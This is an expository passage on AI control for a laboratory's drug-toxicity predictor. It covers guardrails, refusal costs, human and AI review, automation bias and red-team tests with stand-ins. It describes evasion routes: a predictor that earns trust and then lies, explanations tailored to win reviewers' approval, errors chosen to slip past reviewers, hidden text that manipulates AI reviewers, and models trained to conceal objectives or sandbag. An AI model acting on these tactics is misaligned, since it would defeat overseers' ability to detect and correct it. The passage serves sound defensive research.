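The 2025 paper says a guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the guarded system cannot easily get around it. Using the predictor to guard itself meets this requirement automatically, which is part of the design's appeal. For control, the requirement creates a dilemma. A separate screener of equal ability needs its own argument that it has no goals, and if the laboratory had a convincing one, it could probably apply it to the predictor as well. A weaker screener is easier to trust but also easier to fool. Kim and colleagues' result suggests a further problem with equal ability, which is that bringing a screener up to the predictor's level may also make its mistakes more like the predictor's.

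The requirement makes most sense when the screener must reason to the same conclusion as the predictor. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a toxicity test can show that a highly intelligent predictor's answer is wrong, even though the test itself involves no intelligence.

### When a weak checker can verify a strong system

Computer scientists study this possibility through interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks partly random questions, and the protocol guarantees that a false claim will probably be rejected, however clever the prover is. The control leg needs this kind of guarantee because it holds whatever the prover's goals are.

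The classical results cover claims about a fully specified computation, such as the output of a known program. Claims about drugs also depend on things outside the program, such as laboratory tests or human judgment. Theorists call such a source an oracle, meaning a box that answers questions without showing how it works. (This sense differs from the one in "oracle AI".) An earlier result shows that not all computations of this kind have efficient proofs. If the conclusion changes whenever a single test result changes, the verifier has to repeat every test, so the proof saves no work.

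One way around this is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weak judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. The paper constructs proofs that use a single prover for two special cases. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the verifier needs to consult it only once. In the second, the computation reaches the same conclusion even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

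A simplified version of the robust case shows how it works. Suppose the predictor claims that most of a library of 10,000 compounds would pass the liver-cell test, and the margin is wide enough that at least 5% of the individual results would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. The predictor first commits to all 10,000 results. The laboratory then picks 90 compounds at random and tests them. If 5% of the results are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is

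1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%

The same 90 tests would be enough for a library of a million. The full protocols are more complicated because one test may depend on the result of another, and the prover must also show that it combined the results correctly.

Many safety claims are not robust. "No compound in this library is toxic" becomes false if one result is wrong, and testing 90 compounds at random from a library of 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of finding a single toxic one. A guardrail's estimate of harm is even harder to check, because nobody can write down a practical computation that outputs the correct probability of a liver injury in 2032.

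In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider a company that wants to prove a drug candidate's properties to a partner without revealing the molecule. They prove that no method can do this for every computation that relies on an oracle, even if the verifier can run for as long as the original computation did. Debate doesn't remove this obstacle. Their solution is to have the testing laboratory digitally sign each result. A prover can then show efficiently that a conclusion follows from genuine results, without needing a robust computation or an honest opponent.

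Signed results would be useful even to a laboratory with no secrets to protect, because a predictor could not invent a test. But the proof is only as trustworthy as whoever runs the tests and keeps the signing key safe. It also shows only that the conclusion follows from the tests, so scientists would still have to establish whether the tests predict what happens in patients.

### What refusals cost

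Harmful answers are rare, so most of the answers that even an accurate guardrail blocks will be harmless. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 models that screen text for language models. One of the better balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones. Forecasting harm is a different task, but suppose a laboratory's guardrail had the same error rates, and 2 of a day's 1,000 answers were harmful. It would block about 91 harmless answers and, on average, 1.8 harmful ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be false alarms. The laboratory's chemists may learn from experience to treat every refusal as a nuisance.

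Refusals have drawbacks even when they are justified. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model a defender and an attacker who receive the same advice from an AI system. They prove that, for a broad class of such contests, advice that always lets the defender work out the best strategy also lets an equally able attacker work out the best reply. Refusing to answer denies help to both. This trade-off concerns misuse, so it would exist even if the predictor had no goals.

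In one example from the same paper, the system knows which of four equally likely situations holds. Always revealing the situation gives the defender an average payoff of 0.5, no better than never revealing it, but revealing it in only two of the four cases raises the payoff to 0.75. Mattsson and colleagues also suggest vetting users, which is easy for a laboratory with twelve chemists. It could send an answer about a hazardous compound only to its safety team.

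Withholding an answer can also do harm. Suppose a doctor is waiting for advice about the dose of an antidote for a poisoned patient, who has a 10% chance of dying with an answer and a 30% chance without one. If H is the patient's death, Δ is −1.35 and the scaffold releases the answer. If H is death from a wrong dose, the probability might be 2% with an answer and 0.1% without one, because a doctor who gets no answer gives no antidote. Δ is then 3.0, and the scaffold withholds an answer that would have improved the patient's chance of survival.

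Including the harm of not answering in H fixes this example, but a dishonest predictor could then exaggerate that harm to get a bad answer released. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis in settings where abstaining carries risk. Their limit for the whole deployment compares a system with one that never answers, so a system could stay within the limit while withholding answers that would have saved many patients' lives.

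A laboratory therefore has to decide in advance what happens after a refusal. The 2025 paper mentions falling back on a simpler AI system with narrower limits, or passing the question to a person. If the question is about an untested compound, the company can rely on the toxicity test it would have run anyway. A question about a poisoned patient at night can go to a toxicologist only if one is on call.

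## Having people review the answers

The toxicologist who takes over when the guardrail refuses could also read the answers it lets through. People can notice dangers that no rule covers, and their judgement doesn't come from the predictor's weights. Their review gives less protection if they often miss wrong answers or if the predictor can easily influence them.

### What the laboratory has to decide

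The laboratory can review every answer, a random sample, or only the answers behind important decisions. It also has to choose the reviewers. A toxicologist on the project knows the compounds best but may want them to succeed, while an outsider without that stake needs longer to understand each question.

The review also depends on what the reviewers see. A reviewer who sees only "toxicity 0.05" has to judge the number from the laboratory's data and their own knowledge. If the predictor's explanation is included, the reviewer can check its reasons, but the predictor may have chosen them to win approval.

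Finally, the laboratory decides whether a reviewer can block an answer or only comment on it afterwards. Blocking can prevent harm, but it makes chemists wait and gives a lot of weight to one person's opinion, when expert opinions vary widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees separately judged the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A blocked answer should therefore go to a second reviewer or a laboratory test before anyone discards it.

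### How many errors people find

The best evidence about human reviewers comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers reported. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reports in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

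The trial also removed the authors' names from some reviewers' copies of the paper and required some reviewers to sign their reports. Neither change helped, and the group averages stayed between 1.7 and 2.1. So a laboratory shouldn't expect its reviewers to find more errors just because they must sign for each answer.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. Some reviewers took a course and others studied a training package, but neither made much difference. The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it. In another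 study, which *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites, 68% of reviewers failed to realise that a made-up paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

A laboratory's reviewers might do better than the journal reviewers did. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, don't expect sabotage, and may see a flaw without mentioning it, whereas a laboratory can have a toxicologist whose job is to find false answers and who can order a test. But the planted errors were visible in the text, and a false toxicity estimate can come with an explanation in which every sentence is true.

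### How AI reviewers compare

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to general-purpose AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93. The seven that all of them missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the study had reported all its measures. This gap matters because a predictor can mislead people by leaving things out. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a person using it would have a lot to sort through.

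*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 357 errors in 30 papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Systems generally found blatant errors more easily than subtle ones, and most had false-positive rates below 10%.

Checking sources and calculations helped more than reading alone. In astrophysics, one model given detailed instructions found 79% of the numerical errors by reading and 91% when it could also run code. Misdescribed citations were the hardest errors to find. A system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of them, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, retrieving the cited papers gave no clear advantage.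 No model can know a new compound from the literature, so an AI reviewer will probably need the laboratory's own test records.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82–86% for three AI models, which newer models have since replaced. However, the models' correct criticisms were more often important. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of comparisons, against 3% for two human reviewers, so adding a second person produces more new criticisms than adding a second AI model.

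AI reviewers can miss critical errors even in mathematical proofs, which ought to be easier to review because everything needed to judge them is on the page. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* reports that, given 48 proofs that all contained critical errors, GPT-5 accepted 7, and that taking the majority of five judgements didn't solve the problem. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that AI judges may identify a fatal error and still give the proof generous credit. A laboratory should therefore pay more attention to the flaws an AI reviewer lists than to its overall verdict.

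### Deference to machine advice

People who review a predictor's answers may go along with them because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the
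 rate fell from 82% to 46%.

A goal-directed predictor could build trust by answering honestly for months and lying only when it mattered to its goals. Reviewers who had checked hundreds of honest answers would have good reason to trust the next one.

Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The lower score also covers the three cases without deliberate errors, so accuracy probably fell further in the three with them.

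In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people reasoning puzzles and let most of them consult an AI assistant. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Access also raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

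In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct solutions and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. A laboratory can pay reviewers for catching errors, but it can give immediate feedback only where it already knows the correct answer.

Deference isn't always this strong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. These rates aren't directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, which counts only cases where people chose to ask the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. So a laboratory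 needs to measure automation bias among its own reviewers, and should also count how many good answers they block.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify. To reduce over-reliance, a toxicologist could start with the question and the measured data, write down an estimate, and only then see the predictor's number and explanation. This takes longer than only reviewing the answer, but it gives the laboratory a second forecast to compare with the predictor's.

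### When the reviewer is the audience

In those experiments, the bad advice wasn't tailored to the person reading it. A goal-directed predictor needs the reviewer to approve its answer, and it can choose the explanation most likely to get that approval. At 30 minutes per answer, a full-time reviewer reads 16 explanations a day, probably more than any chemist does. The reviewer may therefore be more exposed to the predictor's influence than anyone else in the laboratory.

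Recent experiments suggest that AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation may explain much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the most persuasive setups produced 22.1 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. A reviewer with 30 minutes to check 22 claims has about 80 seconds for each.

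Warning reviewers that an AI may try to persuade them may not protect them from being persuaded. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Shorter replies didn't clearly weaken it either, although they halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of claims by about a third. Only removing facts and reasoned argument made a clear difference.

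This experiment doesn't show that people who have heard a warning would accept false evidence, because they may be right to change their minds when they see good evidence. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can also persuade people toward false beliefs. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model, typically sending four or five messages. Afterwards, a fresh copy of the model, given the full conversation and the persuader's instructions, rebutted each false claim. A laboratory trying to undo a predictor's influence would have the log, but no comparable instructions to reveal the predictor's goal.

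A toxicologist reading about liver cells should be harder to mislead than a member of the public discussing politics, because the toxicologist has expertise and access to tests, and reads a fixed explanation instead of facing a persuader that can respond to objections. Still, the laboratory could limit the predictor to a few claims, each linked to a measurement that the reviewer can check. It would lose some useful explanations, because facts are also what make an explanation informative.

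The laboratory also must not keep whichever version of the predictor reviewers approve most often, because that would select for the ability to win approval and break the rule of consequence-invariance.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the laboratory's predictor gives 10,000 answers a day and each review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each. If a chemist could answer each question in about 30 minutes without the predictor, reviewing every answer would save no time.

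Thirty minutes may be too little for a difficult answer. In one trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers without extra training averaged 109 minutes per manuscript. At that pace, full review would take about 2,260 people. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe a similar backlog in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, where one group of AI agents wrote more research notes within a day than the two of them could read in a week.

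A random sample is much cheaper. Reviewing 2% of the answers means 200 reviews, which take 100 hours, so 12 or 13 people are enough. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the bad answers they see. This is better than the journal reviewers managed, and the rate will probably fall as the predictor becomes more capable. Each bad answer then has a

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

chance of being caught. If a predictor's plan needs 20 bad answers, the chance that reviewers catch none of them is

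0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

The plan would need about 300 bad answers before the laboratory had a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Catching one of the plan's 20 answers may not be enough to raise suspicion, since honest predictors make mistakes too. If the laboratory becomes suspicious only after catching two, the plan escapes suspicion 98% of the time. Reviewers should therefore search the log for related answers whenever they find a serious error, even if it seems innocent.

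Full review is far stronger if reviewers have an independent 50% chance of catching each bad answer, because the chance of missing all 20 is then 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. But reviewers might instead catch half of the errors because they always notice some kinds and never notice others. A predictor that uses only the kinds they miss would then get all 20 bad answers past them. The journal trials suggest that the kind of error matters, since reviewers noticed biased randomization much more often than most other flaws.

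### Getting more from the same reviewers

The laboratory can choose how to use its 200 daily reviews. The table gives the chance that reviewers miss all 20 bad answers, assuming again that each review has a separate 50% chance of catching a bad one:

| Use of 200 reviews | Chance of missing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 200 random answers, one reviewer each | 82% |
| 100 random answers, two reviewers each | 86% |
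| 200 highest-stakes answers, including all 20 bad ones | About one in a million |
| 200 highest-stakes answers, including 3 of the bad ones | 12.5% |
| 200 highest-stakes answers, including none of the bad ones | 100% |

Sorting answers by stakes helps most when harm requires a few important false answers, such as low toxicity estimates for compounds about to enter trials. The scaffold should do the sorting, based on the decisions that depend on each answer, because the predictor could rank its own false answers as unimportant. Sorting fails when harm comes from many minor answers, or when an answer becomes important only later. Using half of the reviews for randomly chosen answers gives some protection. If none of the 20 bad answers are among the high-stakes ones, this lowers the chance of missing all of them from 100% to about 90%.

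Adding a second reviewer to a random sample is a poor use of reviewing time because the laboratory can then check only half as many answers, as the table shows. It makes more sense for a decision that could kill someone. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching an error, roughly the rate in the journal trials, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the two will catch it. They need to work separately, since a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may defer to it. The laboratory also has to decide whether either reviewer can block an answer alone, which involves the same trade-off as with several AI screeners.

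Delaying the use of an answer gives the laboratory time to test it, and lets a reviewer examine all the answers about a compound together. If a binding test takes three days, a one-week delay can let reviewers use a test result instead of an opinion. But waiting achieves little if nobody runs a test. Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second limit reduced people's accuracy on puzzles they solved alone from 47% to 33%, yet people followed wrong AI advice about equally often with and without the limit. More time may therefore improve reviewers' own reasoning without making them less likely to defer to the AI. Delay also doesn't help in an emergency, and it puts a careful laboratory at a disadvantage against faster rivals.

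AI assistance changes the numbers most. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper in Litvak's test, so an AI reviewer could examine all 10,000 answers for $3,000 a day. Suppose it flags 500 answers, including 70% of the bad ones. Having people review all 500 would take 31 reviewers. If they confirm half of the bad answers they see, each bad answer has a 35% chance of being caught, and the chance of missing all 20 bad answers is about 0.02%.

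That estimate depends heavily on the 70%, which is close to what the best systems achieved on errors researchers had planted. A goal-directed predictor could choose errors that AI reviewers tend to miss, such as omissions. Adding more AI reviewers has the same problem as adding more AI screeners, which is that they share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite evidence that text hidden in a submission can manipulate AI reviewers.

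People who use an AI reviewer may also defer to it, and may stop looking for errors if it flags none. But the human judges who graded mathematical proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) said that AI-written summaries made them faster and more accurate at finding errors. To get some of that benefit with less deference, a toxicologist could record a verdict before reading the AI reviewer's list of possible flaws, then revise it if necessary. The laboratory should also send some unflagged answers to people, without telling them which ones the AI reviewer has passed.

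## Testing the controls with stand-ins

The estimates of how often reviewers catch a bad answer came from medical journals and assumptions. A laboratory can measure its own rate by having someone deliberately give its reviewers bad answers. A stand-in is a person or model given a hidden goal to test whether the controls detect it. No laboratory has a confirmed goal-directed predictor, so a stand-in is the closest available substitute.

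### One trial from start to finish

The laboratory first chooses a harm that it can stage safely. It might take an archived compound that it knows damages the liver, give it a new code name, and add it to the candidates for a drug trial. The stand-in's secret goal is to get this compound approved. The stand-in answers the questions about the compound, while the real predictor or honest experts answer the other questions. Every answer goes through the usual rounding, guardrail, coherence checks and review. The exercise ends when the chemists approve or reject the compound, and a manager who knows the secret cancels any approval before anyone acts on it.

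The laboratory also needs exercises in which every answer is honest, and it should run both kinds with the controls off for comparison. With 100 exercises of each kind in each condition, the results might be:

| Outcome | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal: toxic compound approved | 60 | 8 |
| Hidden goal: someone became suspicious | 0 | 45 |
| All honest: someone became suspicious | 0 | 12 |
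| All honest: good compound approved | 90 | 81 |

Here the controls fail 8% of the time, detect the stand-in 45% of the time, and raise a false alarm in 12% of honest exercises. They also make the laboratory lose a tenth of its good compounds. They prevent harm more often than they detect its source, because a routine toxicity test can stop a compound without making anyone doubt the adviser who recommended it. The liver-injury claim depends on the first row. Detection matters too, because a predictor that nobody suspects can try to cause harm again.

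### Chess advisers who want the player to lose

Chess is useful for studying bad advice because programs play far better than any human and a game's result is clear within hours. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training some chess oracles to help the player win and others to make the player lose by giving advice that looks good enough to follow. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one is advising. The player picks a move before seeing the oracle's suggestion, then either keeps that move or switches, which shows whether the advice changed the decision.

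The result they most wanted was how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. In a simplified version, following a friendly oracle raises the player's chance of winning by a, and following a hostile one lowers it by b. If p is the probability that the oracle is friendly, following it pays when

p > b / (a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the oracle's advice is worth having only if the probability that the oracle is friendly is above 0.6. If the player learns to spot the worst advice and b falls to 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.2. A laboratory could use this threshold to measure its controls, since good controls make advice worth having even from a source the laboratory largely distrusts.

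Miller and colleagues also explain when an adviser can earn trust. Suppose a player may open two of many doors, one at a time, with advice before each. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. A friendly adviser points to the large prize first, but a hostile one doesn't, because the trust it would gain is worth less to it than the prize it would give away. A player who finds the large prize can therefore trust the second suggestion. But if another door hides a trap that works only on the second turn and loses the player far more than the large prize is worth, a hostile adviser will give away the prize to be trusted later. Similarly, a predictor's honest answers about minor compounds are little evidence that it can be trusted if a later answer could do much more harm than those answers do good.

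People have since played such games with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first, from 2023, in which a weak amateur played a computer with help from three people rated roughly 700 points higher. One adviser was honest and two wanted the player to lose. The player won, so the controls in effect prevented the harm, but they didn't identify its source. Afterwards, the player gave a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest adviser.

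The player judged the moves rather than the advisers, and avoided risky positions even when most of the advisers recommended them. This caution also led the player to reject a sound sacrifice from the honest adviser because it looked like a trap. The player was lucky, too. One liar spent most of the game building trust, but the computer's position collapsed before he could use that trust. He also invented an objection to a move the honest adviser supported, and later analysis showed the objection was correct.

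In a second game, a beginner was short of time and had much stronger advisers. The beginner made a capture that one lying adviser recommended and the honest adviser called a blunder, and lost the game. Two games can't show how often people would resist bad advice, but the second suggests that resisting it is much harder when the advisers are far more skilled than the player.

### An expert who sabotages research

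A larger experiment used research projects instead of chess. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. One expert carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, each time examining one project and estimating the probability of sabotage. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, a detailed log of the work, AI assistance, and permission to run experiments.

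When an audit of a sabotaged project is paired at random with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project has the higher estimate 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. The expert had planted 33 flaws. Auditors fully identified a flaw in 17% of their opportunities, and nobody even partially identified 16 of the 33.

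The best AI auditors probably did better, although they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the sabotaged project the higher estimate 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the flaws. Even so, no human or AI auditor fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws.

False alarms were also common. When auditors flagged every project they thought at least 50% likely to be sabotaged, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. At the same rates, if 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 98% of the flagged projects would be honest. Honest research also contains mistakes and odd choices, which auditors have to distinguish from deliberate ones.

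A saboteur has far more ways to hide sabotage in a research project than in a toxicity score, which a chemist can check with one test. The experiment is therefore a better guide to reviewing long explanations than single numbers.

A laboratory should let its stand-ins answer honestly until they see a good opportunity for sabotage. The expert had to sabotage every assigned project, while a real predictor could wait for such an opportunity. After finishing each sabotaged version, the expert rated how easy it would be to catch. No human or AI auditor identified any flaw in the two attacks rated hardest to catch, although auditors remained generally suspicious of them.

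### Models trained to hide an objective

Each of the expert's projects took days or weeks. A model with a hidden objective takes effort to train, but auditors can then examine it as often as they like.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

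That test covered one model with one objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. These included withholding information from users who might harm animals and slightly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it also had the most helpful additional tool.

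The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A laboratory that trained all its stand-ins by the easiest group's method could therefore measure a success rate more than twice what it would get against the hardest group. Even the hardest group may be easier to audit than a model whose goal developed gradually, because narrow training of this kind can leave clearer traces.

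Auditors may also flag models that are hiding nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to find which of five models were hiding their ability on tests. Two were, and the other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two that were hiding their ability and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

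Training was better at removing the problem than detecting it. After a single correct demonstration of the task, the models that had been hiding their ability showed it in full, but some of the other models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The recovered ability is encouraging for a laboratory that mainly wants accurate answers, although a model with a hidden goal might resist such training better than these models did.

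*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives another example of false alarms. An auditor examined a model with no planted objective, without being told that it had none. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that it had none. With two other sets of instructions, the figure was about half. A test needs stand-ins without planted objectives as well as stand-ins with them, because a method that flags every model would get a perfect score if all the stand-ins had planted objectives.

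Anthropic had a better result with less secretive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two innocent models. A researcher using an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had found damning examples for the other two, but they were obscured by averages over about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found these examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A laboratory should likewise have people read its most suspicious cases instead of relying on an average.

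These audits test whether people can discover that a model has a hidden objective, not whether harm gets past a laboratory's controls. They still help a laboratory interpret a year without alarms, which is weak evidence of safety if the monitoring may be unable to detect goals. If that monitoring has repeatedly exposed trained stand-ins, the laboratory has some reason to treat the lack of alarms as evidence of safety.

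### Planting known bad answers

The easiest stand-in to make is a single false answer that the laboratory inserts among real ones. Airports have long used this method because their screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener notices and gives immediate feedback.

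*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged 34% of the images to contain visible errors or show an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners may therefore have detected some of the planted images by recognising that they were tests.

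Screeners have done much worse in undercover tests. According to Fortune (2015), testers got weapons and explosives past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different countries and the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches. But they still show why a laboratory shouldn't assume it would catch a determined opponent as often as it catches planted answers.

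A laboratory should also have outsiders plant the test answers, and should set a deadline for fixing any weaknesses they expose. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined covert tests run by the Transportation Security Administration's headquarters and airport staff. It concluded that the agency couldn't ensure the quality of the tests run by airport staff. Inspectors had also submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 none had been formally resolved.

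Planting targets can improve reviewing as well as measure it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary displays helped them find more of the ordinary targets, with no clear increase in false alarms. But when there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared among the planted cases.

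A laboratory that plants two false answers among each day's 200 reviews would have about 500 results after a year of working days. If reviewers catch around 30%, those results are enough to estimate their catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. The scaffold must keep each planted answer away from the chemists and notify the reviewer afterwards that it was false. The laboratory should keep planting false answers for as long as it relies on this estimate, because reviewers may become less alert when the planting stops.

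The three kinds of stand-in have different strengths:

| Stand-in | Can it adapt to the controls? | Practical number of trials | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Yes | Tens | Knows no more than a person does |
| Trained model | To the extent that its training allows | Thousands | Its goal was put there deliberately |
| Planted answer | No | Hundreds a year | Doesn't carry out a plan across many answers |

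A laboratory can measure its reviewers continuously with planted answers, test its monitoring with trained models, and have a smaller number of experts look for weaknesses that nobody anticipated.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the controls stop a stand-in in 300 independent trials out of 300. If they really fail with probability p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

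p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate against this stand-in is below about 1%. When there are no failures in at least a few dozen trials, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

The laboratory's written claim is that the controls fail at most one time in ten, which takes far fewer trials to support. With no failures, 29 trials are enough, and with one failure, 46 are. The invented result at the start of this section, 8 failures in 100 trials, would not support the claim because the 95% upper bound is about 14%, even though the observed rate is below the 10% limit.

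A trial here means a complete attempt to cause the harm. If one stand-in gives 300 false answers as part of a single plan, the laboratory has run one trial. The laboratory may also learn little from repeated attempts by the same stand-in. Suppose ten stand-ins make 30 attempts each, and each stand-in uses a method that either always works or never does. The 300 attempts then provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models and one team of auditors, say they can't offer statistical guarantees.

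These bounds apply only to the stand-ins the laboratory tested, when they face the same controls. More trials of the same kind can't show whether a real goal-directed predictor would do better than the stand-ins.

### From the stand-in to a real predictor

The most obvious difference between a stand-in and the predictor is ability. A toxicologist who plays the stand-in can't exploit a fact about liver cells that only the predictor has discovered. The laboratory can compensate by giving the stand-in advantages. Shenoy and colleagues told their expert the honest result before each sabotaged version was started and set no limit on thinking time. Knowing the honest result may have been a substantial advantage, because researchers who tried to predict the honest results were fully right only about 40% of the time. A laboratory can also train a copy of the predictor to pursue a hidden goal, which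 gives the stand-in much of the predictor's knowledge. These measures help until the predictor becomes more capable than any stand-in the laboratory can find or make. After that, the laboratory has to extrapolate from its tests.

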